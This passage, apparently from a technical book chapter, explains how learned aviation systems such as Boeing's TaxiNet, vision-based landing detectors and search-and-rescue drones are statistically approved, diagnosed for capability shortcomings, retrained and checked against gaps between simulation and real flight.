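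The rule starts by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F)$$

From this curve, testers calculate the probability that the controller meets the requirement. They approve the controller if this probability reaches 95%, reject it if the probability falls to 5%, and otherwise run another landing. Jiang and Yang required at least 30 landings before a decision and stopped at 100.

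Of the twelve versions, nine were rejected, one was approved and two were left undecided. One of the undecided versions landed safely in about 96% of its runs, above the required 95%, but the probability that it truly met the requirement was only 57%. The approved version landed safely in 99% of its runs, and the probability that it met the requirement was 96%. Both would have been approved if their success rates had simply been compared with 95%.

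Under this rule, a controller that never fails needs 58 landings for approval, and one that fails once needs 92. The 58 is close to the 60 that the 3/$n$ bound gives for a 5% failure rate. For a limit of one in a billion, approval would again require about three billion faultless runs. Testers could approve sooner by starting from a more optimistic belief, but much of the confidence would then come from that belief rather than from the tests.

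The requirement is also very loose by aviation standards, since it tolerates one unsafe landing in 20. Jiang and Yang describe their limits of 30 and 100 landings as experimental settings, not certification requirements. The finding still applies to real approvals, where a success rate just above the requirement is weak evidence that the controller meets it.

The rule requires independent runs, so testers cannot reuse runs from a search that steered towards failure. The result also applies only to the version they tested. One controller went from 94% safe landings to 87% after another million steps of training, so approval of the earlier version would not have justified approving the later one.

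### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

All these estimates depend on the operational likelihood model. Jiang and Yang warn that a controller approved under one set of operating conditions may perform quite differently under another. The first example shows how directly an error in the model affects the answer. Suppose testers keep the same 200 runs and the same 50 failures and change only the assumed frequency of sun in the camera:

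| Assumed frequency | Weight of each failure | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 approaches | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 |

The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency. Which row is right can be determined only from service records, not from more simulator runs. Measuring a frequency of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% would require records of roughly 100,000 approaches. Those records also have to come from representative runways, because a west-facing runway with heavy evening traffic will have the sun in the camera far more often than a north-facing one.

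Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the assumed distributions and recommend learning these from flight data. Their distribution for distance needs particular care because it represents how much the system needs a detection, which grows as the aircraft gets closer, rather than how often the camera takes images at each distance. An aircraft at a steady speed spends as much time between 3 and 4 nautical miles from the runway as between 1 and 2, so its camera takes as many images in each range. Under their distribution, a detector that missed every runway beyond 2.75 nautical miles and found all the others would have a failure probability of about 0.006, close to the published figure. If every distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles were equally likely, the probability would be 0.32.

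Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. The lower one gives little weight to misses that the system still has time to make up for. The higher one is the share of images in which the detector finds nothing. A regulator who reads only "failure probability 0.0058" could easily mistake it for that share.

The likelihood of a failure also depends on whether the conditions that cause it tend to occur together. If low sun occurs in 1 approach in 20 and a wet runway in 1 in 10, testers who treat them as independent will expect both in 1 approach in 200. Rain usually comes with cloud, which hides the sun, so the true figure may be ten times lower. At an airport where showers often clear before sunset, it may be higher than 1 in 200.

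The same problem arises when another aircraft taxis onto the runway during final approach. In the scenario used to compare search methods, the system failed only for intrusions on a 100-metre stretch of the runway during half an hour of low sun. These make up 0.25% of intrusions if every place and time is equally likely. If an intruder appears in one approach in a million, the system would fail 2.5 times per billion approaches.

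But aircraft normally enter a runway from a taxiway. If a taxiway on that stretch accounts for a third of all intrusions, the rate rises to about 17 per billion. If no taxiway joins the runway there, the rate falls almost to zero. All three calculations use the same landing system and simulator runs.

### Why a never-before-seen case has no agreed probability

A case that is missing from the training data can still have a well-founded probability. Aviation authorities have recorded runway incursions for decades, so testers can estimate their frequency even for a network that trained only on clear runways. Estimating the probability becomes difficult when a case is also missing from the records and from the designers' list of hazards.

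If a known kind of event has never happened in 10 million recorded approaches, the 3/$n$ bound puts its frequency between zero and 3 in 10 million. The upper end is 300 times higher than one in a billion. An analyst could assume the upper end to be cautious, or one in a trillion because the event seems far-fetched, and either figure would be consistent with the records.

The estimated likelihood of a failure also depends on how analysts describe the event. They could classify the LaGuardia collision as a vehicle on a runway, which happens often enough to estimate a rate, or as a fire truck without a transponder crossing in front of a landing jet at night, which may appear in the records only once. Each added detail leaves fewer matching events, and analysts cannot tell from the records which details matter to a particular network. If the network fails because of the truck's flashing lights,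 the relevant frequency is how often flashing lights appear near the runway, but testers learn this only after seeing the failure.

Analysts cannot do this calculation for a case that nobody has thought of. An operational likelihood model spreads a total probability of 1 over the conditions it lists, so any unlisted condition implicitly gets zero. Testers could reserve some probability for unlisted conditions. If they reserve 1 approach in 10,000 and make the worst-case assumption that the system fails in all of them, the estimate of 0.0005 in the first example rises to 0.0006. That change is tolerable, but nobody has the data to decide how much to reserve. To meet a limit of one in a billion under the same assumption, testers would have to show that unlisted conditions arise in fewer than one approach in a billion.

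## From single failures to a capability shortcoming

Developers can learn from a failure probability how often a system fails, but not what to repair. A list of failed runs is not much more useful. Suppose the landing system fails to go around when another aircraft stops 1,450 metres down the runway at 17:20. Developers could train the network on that exact scene and see it pass the next test, while the system still fails when the other aircraft stops at 1,420 metres at 17:30.

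What they need to find is the capability shortcoming, a describable class of situations that the system cannot handle. Here it might be any aircraft more than 1,400 metres down the runway in the glare of a low sun. A correct description predicts the results of runs that nobody has tried yet. Testers and developers can get from failed runs to such a description, and then to a repair, in six steps:

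1. Group the failures by the conditions they share.
2. Propose a cause for each group.
3. Vary that cause alone.
4. Locate the component that gives the wrong output.
5. Repair that component, or change the system around it.
6. Test again, including the conditions that used to pass.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took one system through all six.

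### Boeing's TaxiNet and its first test

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. Like the taxiing system that Julian and colleagues tested, it has a camera on the wing and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

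A team at Berkeley tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs them in a simulator (here X-Plane) and records a robustness value for each run. Boeing did not tell the team which images it had used for training, so the testers did not know where to expect gaps. They described the conditions in Scenic, a language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Their program varied six parameters:

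- the starting point along the runway, from 0 to 2,000 metres
- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres to either side
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6:00 to 18:00
- the type of cloud, out of six
- the amount of rain, with none in two thirds of the runs

An aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline violates the 1.5-metre requirement immediately. Fremont and colleagues therefore relaxed it for these tests. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. If $e(s)$ is its distance from the centreline at second $s$, the robustness value is:

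$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\ \min_{t \le s \le 30}\ \big(1.5 - e(s)\big)$$

An aircraft that stays within 1.1 metres from second 8 onwards scores at least +0.4. If it instead strays to 3.5 metres at second 25, it scores −2, however well it did before.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed specification 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. The program made a start 30 degrees off the centreline as likely as a straight one, so these figures do not show how often the system would fail in service. They come from a repeat of the experiment, which led to the same conclusions as the first round. Boeing had by then revealed how it trained the network, and the Berkeley team trained its own copy to check that differences between the two sites' computers did not affect the results.

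### Grouping the failures

With only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues could find the groups by plotting the robustness value against each parameter. Nearly all runs in the late morning passed, while in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline. The starting point along the runway made little difference, except that aircraft starting between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres typically ended up some 30 metres beyond the limit. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the images this crossing hides the centreline and the edge markings. Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light and the failures at the crossing to the missing markings.

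Cloud had a less obvious effect. At 8:00, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 14:00 the reverse was true. Brightness could not explain the afternoon failures, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Because the shadow is faint under cloud, they proposed that it caused the failures.

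A plot against cloud type alone could have hidden this pattern, because cloud hurt performance in the morning and helped it in the afternoon. With dozens of parameters, nobody could inspect every combination by eye. *AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes using language models to explain failed drone flights from the simulator's records and suggest follow-up tests. In its example, a drone loses sight of a missing person near dense foliage during wind gusts and poor satellite reception, and the follow-up tests include stronger gusts and an earlier loss of reception. The paper warns that a language model may produce a neat explanation for a failure that had several causes. The model's suggestions are therefore hypotheses that testers still have to check by experiment.

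### Varying one cause alone

To check the shadow hypothesis, Fremont and colleagues fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They then repeated the series with shadows switched off in X-Plane and everything else unchanged. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon in the normal series, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

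In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give precise terms for what such a test establishes. They studied simulated cars that crash on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. A set of obstacles is a sufficient explanation if the crash still happens when all the other obstacles are removed. It is a necessary explanation if removing the set prevents the crash. In both cases, the set must contain no obstacle that could be left out.

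The obstacles that are enough to cause a crash can differ from those whose removal prevents it. In one crash that Yaacov and colleagues studied, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, but removing obstacle 3 did not prevent it because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together prevented it, although those two alone could not cause it. Nineteen obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets, so testers can't try them all. Yaacov and colleagues first ran random trials to find sets of obstacles whose removal changed the outcome. They then prioritized obstacles from the smallest of these sets and needed about 110 to 2,300 runs on average, depending on the track.

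The test with shadows switched off shows that shadows were necessary for the afternoon fluctuations. To show that they are sufficient, testers would have to add a shadow to a noon scene that TaxiNet normally handles. The problem in the example with obstacles 1 and 3 can also arise here. A run that starts at the crossing at 14:30 has both a shadow and missing markings, so it would probably fail even with shadows off. A tester who looked only at that run would wrongly conclude that shadows do no harm.

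Fremont and colleagues describe this kind of test only for the shadow. Dim light and hidden markings are plausible causes of the other two shortcomings, but the evidence for them is weaker. For example, the camera could have trouble at the crossing because the pavement changes there, not because the lines are missing. Testers could check by painting the lines across the crossing in the simulator.

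### Locating the faulty component

A wrong turn can come from the network or the controller. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true values from the simulator in place of the network's two estimates, and every run met the specification. The controller therefore worked when given correct values, and the failures came from the network's errors.

This works for other systems too. If the landing system fails to go around for an aircraft on the runway, testers can give its decision logic the other aircraft's true position. If the system then goes around in time, the detector was at fault; otherwise, the delay came from another part of the system.

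The comparison can also show that the network is not to blame for a failure. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculated the starting positions and headings from which a TaxiNet system would leave the runway, then repeated the calculation for an ideal network that always gives the true values. Some starts remained unsafe, because an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards cannot turn in time, whatever the network outputs. Fremont and colleagues had avoided such cases by choosing ranges from which success was always possible.

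An error that originates in the network may be repairable in the controller. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) tested two networks for the same taxiing task. One was slightly biased when the aircraft was left of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors when the aircraft was well to the right. Both still steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller was robust. A more tolerant controller might have prevented some of TaxiNet's failures too.

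The size of the network's error is also a poor guide to which images matter. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) reports some starting points from which the aircraft recovered despite large network errors, and others from which small errors built up until it ran off the runway. Developers who collected only the images with the largest errors would miss the cases where small errors build up.

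### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues next replaced the training data. They drew new scenes from the Scenic program they had used for testing, took one image of each, and trained the network on a set as large as the original. For another version, they used Halton sampling to spread the scenes evenly. A third version emphasised weak spots, with half of the starting points between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the crossing, and 35% in the first 400 metres, where the retrained networks also had difficulty. The test program places 20% of the starting points in each of these stretches.

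| Training set | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, emphasis on weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, since figures from 4,000 runs vary by about a percentage point either way. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large for this variation to explain. But each row describes a single trained network, and retraining from different random weights might give somewhat different results.

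Retraining on general data eliminated two of the three shortcomings. The network did equally well at all times of day and under every type of cloud, but it still could not handle the crossing. The version retrained with an emphasis on weak spots rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

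The overall success rate can rise despite such losses. Suppose success near the crossing goes from 20% to 60% and success elsewhere falls from 98% to 93%. If a fifth of runs start near the crossing, the overall rate rises from 82.4% to 86.4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how the aircraft will operate. An aircraft that taxis the full runway meets the crossing every time, but it also covers all the stretches where the network got worse.

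Fremont and colleagues also took the network that had reached 82%, added 20% more images to its existing training set and trained it further. It reached 85% with more general images and stayed at 82% with images from conditions where a cross-entropy search had found failures. Adding images of the crossing was the most direct attempt to fix the shortcoming, but it made the system fail more often, lowering the result to 73%.

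The paper does not explain this regression, but later work on drones suggests a possible cause. In *AeroRSI*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network that flies a simulated drone according to written instructions. They returned to moments shortly before a failure, looked for an action that let the drone continue safely, and trained the network on these corrections. When they trained on corrections alone, the drone began to turn more often in ordinary flight, because many corrections are turns. It crashed in 32.0% of test flights, compared with 29.5% when they mixed in ordinary situations where the network was already doing well. Training on images of a runway crossing might similarly have changed how TaxiNet responded to ordinary runway.

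### Failures that appear after a repair

A repair can also expose existing failures, because a flight ends at its first failure and an early crash hides whatever would have gone wrong later. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of finding failures and retraining. The success rate rose from 46.4% to 67.5% and collisions halved, but the share of flights that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.8%. On training routes where the network failed both before and after the first round, the two failures were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when the same network flew a route twice.

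Most of the old repairs kept working in later networks, which could still complete the flight starting from 87–89% of the corrections found in the first round. Testers who retested only the old failures would therefore have seen steady success and missed new failures. They have to run the whole search again after each repair.

### Training and testing with the same program

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on scenes from the same Scenic program as the test scenes, or from a version of it with different starting points. The original network had learned from other data. Part of the rise from 55% to 82% therefore reflects a closer match between training and test data rather than a general gain in ability.

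Each test run started from newly drawn conditions and produced its own sequence of images, so the retrained networks did not simply memorise the answers. But training and testing used the same runway, simulator and ranges of weather and light. The result is evidence that this network design can learn to follow this runway's centreline much more reliably in these conditions, but not that it would improve at another airport or on real camera images.

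Other studies indicate how much smaller a gain can be in a new place. The drone's success rate rose by 27 percentage points on the maps where Wu and colleagues had collected their corrections, but by 9 points on maps it had never visited. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained a version of TaxiNet with failures from one runway at Grant County airport in Washington state. The set of unsafe starting conditions shrank by 20%, and the network's average error also fell by 10% on a runway in Atlanta. But the retrained network did worse than the old one from some starting conditions in Atlanta, and it still failed where another runway joined from the right, a layout the added images did not show. Fremont and colleagues could have measured this effect by keeping one runway out of training, as Dario and colleagues did with their runway images.

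### SYSAI: drawing the boundary of the safe region

Another way to reach a diagnosis is to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, as NASA's SYSAI tool does, rather than collect failures and look for what they share. He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI to an industrial partner's centreline tracker in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*. The tracker has the same layout as TaxiNet, and one of the paper's authors worked at Boeing.

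SYSAI builds a surrogate model by dividing the range of conditions into blocks and fitting a simple formula in each. It keeps many slightly different divisions, and the model is uncertain where their predictions differ. SYSAI then chooses the next test close to the estimated boundary, runs it in the simulator and updates the model. Choosing tests this way reduces the number of runs needed, and one trip down the runway takes about three minutes. Finally, SYSAI fits a geometric shape, such as an ellipse, to the safe region.

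Engineers can read such a shape as a rule. Suppose the safe starts satisfy:

$$\left(\frac{d}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{h}{20}\right)^2 \le 1$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centreline in metres and $h$ the heading error in degrees. A start at 3 metres and 10 degrees gives 0.5 and is safe. A start at 5 metres and 15 degrees gives about 1.26 and is unsafe, although either value alone would have been acceptable. Separate limits of 6 metres and 20 degrees would have allowed this start.

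He and colleagues also simulated faults in the camera. They covered part of the image with a small black square, as a fly or a speck of dirt might. In most positions the square did little harm, but near the horizon and near the nose wheel it caused large deviations. In another series, they varied brightness and contrast, and most of the failed runs ended with the aircraft off the left side of the runway. One failed run ended at the starting point because the aircraft had run out of fuel. That run provides no evidence about the network, so testers should look at what happened in each group before they propose a cause.

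The tracker succeeded most often between about 9:00 and 13:00. He and colleagues attribute the sharp drop after that to the wing's shadow, and the early-morning failures to darker images. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9:00. These results agree with those of Fremont and colleagues at Berkeley, who tested the shadow's effect. SYSAI located only the hours in which the system failed, and He and colleagues inferred the shadow's role from the images.

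In the version of TaxiNet that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, the aircraft's evening shadow had little effect. That network steered towards a painted strip at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. From one starting point, it left the runway in the morning but taxied correctly at night, when the strip was too dark to see. The researchers used a looser limit than Boeing, counting a failure only when the aircraft was 10 metres from the centreline. That can't fully explain the different results, because the NASA team found its shadow failures with a limit of 40 feet, or about 12 metres. Testers therefore cannot assume that one trained network's shadow shortcoming will appear in another with the same task.

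### Looking inside a landing network

Testers can also examine what a network responds to internally. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues did this for a network that finds the four runway corners in a landing image. The network divides the image into 256 squares and describes each with 384 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so they used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in the numbers. Adding up to eight of these patterns reproduces a square's description quite closely.

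Their images came from four sources, a flight simulator and three providers of satellite or aerial scenery. All four show runways from the approach, but with different colours and textures. A pattern that appears equally often in all four probably represents something about runways, which the researchers call content. A pattern that appears mostly in one source probably represents its look, which they call style. They measured this with the coefficient of variation:

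$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the four rates}}{\text{mean of the four rates}}$$

If a pattern appears in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of the squares from four sources, its coefficient is about 0.07. If it appears in 20% of the squares from one source and 1% from each of the others, the coefficient is about 1.4. Valentin and colleagues classed the half of the patterns with the lower coefficients as content. The squares that best matched these patterns showed threshold markings, pavement edges and the horizon.

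They then estimated how much each pattern contributes to the predicted corners, and found that content accounted for about 82%. This helps show whether a network has learned the shape of a runway or relies on accidental features. Testers could use the same analysis to look for a shortcoming before any run fails, for example by checking whether a taxiing network relies on patterns that match shadows.

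The 82% is weak evidence of reliability, though. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content for 80% of its output, but its typical error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The method also misclassifies anything that all four sources have in common. If they all show clear skies, it counts a pattern that depends on a clear sky as content. The researchers have not yet removed individual patterns to see whether the predictions change, which would be equivalent to switching off the shadows.

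### Choosing a response

More training data can help when the centreline is visible in the image. A runway with a shadow on it still has a visible centreline, and TaxiNet learned to follow it. At the crossing the lines are hidden, and more training images cannot make them visible. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and suggest larger training sets, a more complex network and further rounds of testing and repair.

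A new design could supply the missing information. He and Schumann mention a second camera, or a network that receives several consecutive images. Such a network could use the last visible stretch of centreline to guide the aircraft over the crossing.

Redesign can produce large gains, but developers have to interpret the new failures carefully. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) compares three successive designs for a drone that lands on a marker, in 150 simulated scenarios. Success rose from 24.67% to 42% and then 84%, while collisions fell from 71.33% to 3.33%. Poor landings rose from 4% to 12.67%. The paper attributes this rise to a new marker detector and a new obstacle-avoidance system, but far more flights also survived long enough to attempt a landing. Among flights without a collision, 14% ended in poor landings with the first design and 13% with the last, so the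 drone had not become worse at landing.

Developers can instead narrow the operational design domain. He and Schumann turned the time-of-day results into a rule that the tracker may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. This is quick and needs no retraining, but it excludes more than half of the hours between 6:00 and 18:00. The rule also seems too permissive, since their results show performance dropping after 14:00. Time of day is only a proxy for the position of the shadow, which also depends on the season and the runway's direction, so a limit on the sun's angle relative to the aircraft would fit better. Limiting the hours would not help at the crossing, where developers would have to exclude every runway that intersects another.

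The remaining option is to leave the shortcoming in place and switch to a fallback when it matters. One of He and Schumann's two networks performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt on the lens, so their system switches to it when dirt covers a critical part of the image. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a runtime monitor on the failures they had found and let it slow the aircraft whenever an image looked dangerous. The share of starting conditions from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a larger reduction than they achieved by retraining. A taxiing aircraft can slow down or stop, but one on final approach has to go around. If another aircraft is on the runway, a fallback for the landing system has to trigger early enough to meet the 16-second deadline.

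## Whether a failure in simulation is a failure in flight

Fremont and colleagues used the X-Plane simulator to find and repair TaxiNet's shortcomings, and Moss and colleagues used it to estimate how often Xwing's detector would miss a runway. Simulator results can mislead testers, because a system that fails in simulation may succeed in the air, and one that passes may fail there.

A false failure, which occurs only in simulation, wastes the developers' time, and retraining on it may make the network worse in flight. A hidden failure, which occurs in flight but not in simulation, can cause an accident and is harder to find. Testers can try each simulated failure outdoors, but a hidden failure could be in any of thousands of passing runs.

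### Where the two errors come from

Rendered images are often easier for a network than real ones. Daedalean developed its landing system with about 200,000 real images and 30,000 synthetic ones. Balduzzi and colleagues report that after 275 rounds of training, 95% of the errors in the runway's vertical position were below 4.8 pixels on the synthetic training images and below 16.8 pixels on the real ones. Part of this gap may come from the labels, which are exact for synthetic images but hand-drawn for real ones. Still, testers who had only the synthetic images would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

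A real camera adds colour fringes and dark corners from its lens and noise from its sensor. Daedalean's image generator can imitate these effects, but a simulator that leaves them out gives the network cleaner images than it will get in flight, which can hide failures. Rendering can also cause false failures, for example when a distant aircraft flickers between frames because it is only a few pixels wide.

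Simulated aircraft follow simplified equations. If the equations let the engines reach full thrust instantly, a simulated go-around may clear an obstacle that a real aircraft would hit because its engines need several seconds.

Other traffic in a simulation usually follows a script. If every scripted aircraft takes off promptly after lining up, no run will include the 19-second stop that the Boeing 737 made on the runway at Austin. Conversely, a scripted truck may drive into the path of a landing aircraft when a real driver would have braked.

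### Re-enacting drone failures outdoors

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, measured how many simulated failures also happen outdoors. They tested Drone Response, a system for search-and-rescue drones. Its conventional software is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as taking off or hovering, and hand-written rules determine when it changes state. The autopilot program, PX4, has its own modes, which a human pilot can change by remote control. Failures can arise when Drone Response's state, PX4's mode and the pilot's commands are inconsistent.

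Chambers and colleagues used fuzzing, which means running a program with many automatically varied inputs. They varied the state of the drone, the command that interrupted it, the delay before the command, and conditions such as wind and GPS noise. They ran 11,160 simulated flights in 248 hours. A decision tree classified 77 of the flights as failures, which were traced to 11 distinct problems. Three were mistakes in the decision tree, which distinguished between two modes that PX4 treats as the same. One was a fault in PX4 itself, and the other seven were faults in how the system changed state or mode.

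Some of the failures depended on timing. When the pilot tried to take manual control within a second of the start of take-off, the drone ignored the command in all 20 simulated runs. It ignored 65% of the commands sent after 1 to 5 seconds and none of those sent after 5 to 10 seconds.

For the outdoor tests, Chambers and colleagues installed the same versions of the software on a six-rotor drone and changed only the coordinates of the route. One person watched the drone's state on a screen and told the pilot when to send the command. They left out two of the eight genuine problems. One needed GPS interference that they could not easily control outdoors, and the other involved a landing mode that might have caused a crash. Four of the remaining six problems occurred again:

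| Failure in simulation | Result outdoors |
|---|---|
| The drone ignores a command to land while hovering | Reproduced: it began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
| It ignores a switch to manual control during take-off | Reproduced |
| It switches rapidly between landing and automatic flight | Reproduced: the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash |
| It ignores a command to return during take-off | Reproduced |
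| It ignores manual control while returning after crossing a geofence | Not reproduced |
| It ignores manual control after a geofence warning | Not reproduced: it responded immediately |

Both mismatches involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross, so Chambers and colleagues suspect that the simulator models geofences poorly. Outdoors, the drone often registered a crossing earlier than they expected.

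Human timing is another possible explanation, because a pilot who waits for a colleague's call cannot reproduce a delay of a fraction of a second. Chance may also play a part. A failure that occurs in 65% of runs will be absent from a single flight 35% of the time, but from three flights in a row only about 4% of the time, so three flights without it would be much stronger evidence.

The sample of six is also small, so four reproduced failures are statistically compatible with a true reproduction rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The study re-enacted only simulated failures, so it measured how often those were false alarms but not how often the simulator missed a real failure. The drone needed no camera images for these tests, but a learned landing system depends on them, so its simulated failures may well reproduce less often.

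Ordinary flying would not have been a substitute for the simulator. Over 18 months, the system's developers ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, but found only one of the eight problems themselves.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated its landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021 in two flights totalling about three and a quarter hours. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches, some to runways the networks had never seen in training. Even eighteen perfect approaches would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, so the flights were more useful for revealing kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures occur.

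The system worked well on two of its four approaches to an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach. On the other two, it also detected a parallel runway and never settled on the right one. Its estimates became so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which is much safer than confidently guiding the aircraft to the wrong runway.

On another Vero Beach runway, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. A simulator that took its scenery and its database from the same source would hide this error, since the two widths would always match.

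The second flight began before sunset. The system coped with severe glare, but as the light faded it found the runway later and later, though still from more than 1 nautical mile away. On the last landing it did not find the runway, while the FAA's pilots could still see it. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw. The conditions were well outside those Daedalean had designed the system for, but the failure shows how a simulator that renders dusk as people see it could make a camera seem to perform better than it does.

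In flight, unlike in a simulator, the aircraft's true position has to be measured. Daedalean's only reference was GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. When GPS and the learned system's estimate differed by a few metres, nobody could tell which was wrong.

### A hundred airports in 81 days

Acubed flew mainly to collect images. Paul Smith, its director of flight test, described the campaign in a talk to flight-test professionals. The team fitted a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron with cameras, a precise inertial navigation unit and a laser altimeter. Over 81 flying days, it flew at least four approaches at each of 100 US airports. The team wanted to find out whether a sample of airports could represent all the others. Smith gave no figures for the accuracy of the landing system.

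Even with this much flying, Smith considers it impossible to capture every condition needed for certification, such as a runway with patches of water after a rainstorm or shadows from clouds. Acubed therefore uses its real images to generate synthetic ones. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, who study runway detection for landing systems, make a similar case for synthetic images, provided that developers reduce the effect of the differences between synthetic and real images.

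The schedule also affected what the cameras recorded. The team flew by day in summer and by night in autumn and winter, so the images may show few snowy runways in daylight. The team avoided icing and sometimes flew at odd hours to stay clear of heavy traffic. These sensible precautions make runway incursions and bad weather even rarer in the data than in service. The flights were therefore not a random sample of airline operations, which matters when testers use the images to check a simulator.

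### Protective limits on the X-62A

Immature software can fly if something else prevents its mistakes from becoming dangerous. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter for testing advanced flight software, and a learned program can fly it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a protective function on this aircraft. The function is not learned. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and blends the escape command with the pilot's:

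$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{escape}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

Here $h$ is, roughly, the smallest margin to any limit during the predicted manoeuvre, and $\beta$ sets how late the function intervenes. If $\beta$ is 0.01 per foot, the escape command has a weight of 5% at a margin of 300 feet, 50% at 70 feet and 100% at zero.

In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios in five flights and tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence and a maximum load of 4 g. The function kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the geofence, but the load briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g.

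Singletary and colleagues trace this violation to their model of the aircraft. In the model, the load approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it, so limiting the command to 4 g is enough. The real control surfaces and their motors respond in a more complicated way. The violation would not have occurred in a simulation built on that model, so this is a small but clear example of a hidden failure caused by the dynamics.

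A human gave the commands, so these flights are evidence about the protective function but not about a learned pilot. The function works with commands from any source, though, so it could supervise a learned pilot in the same way.

### Rendering the same approach five times

Testers can look for some of the simulator's errors without flying, by repeating a test with images from other sources. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends the LARD runway dataset from one source of synthetic images to five. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which drape satellite or aerial photographs over a model of the terrain, and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). A single file describes each camera position, and all five tools render the view from that position. The dataset has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports.

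Bougacha and colleagues first had to align the sources, because the same coordinates can fall several metres apart in different tools. They trained eleven detectors with the same design, five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source, and had clearly the worst average. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best. The Bing Maps detector and the ArcGIS detector did reasonably well on each other's images, which look alike, but less well on images from Flight Simulator.

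Bougacha and colleagues suggest that X-Plane's result arose because the detector became too closely fitted to the simulator's runway models and textures. The amount of data does not explain the result. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), which presents the same dataset, lists 25,550 images from X-Plane and 22,762 from Google Earth Studio.

Scores from different sources are comparable only if the same runways count in each. A small shift in a runway's position can put the aircraft just outside the ODD's approach cone. In a separate experiment, Bougacha and colleagues measured how much these borderline runways affect a detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses runways that count or reports ones that do not. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 when only those runways counted and 0.908 when borderline ones counted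 too. A detector trained on both kinds scored 0.870 and 0.967 under the same two rules, so changing only which runways counted reversed the detectors' ranking.

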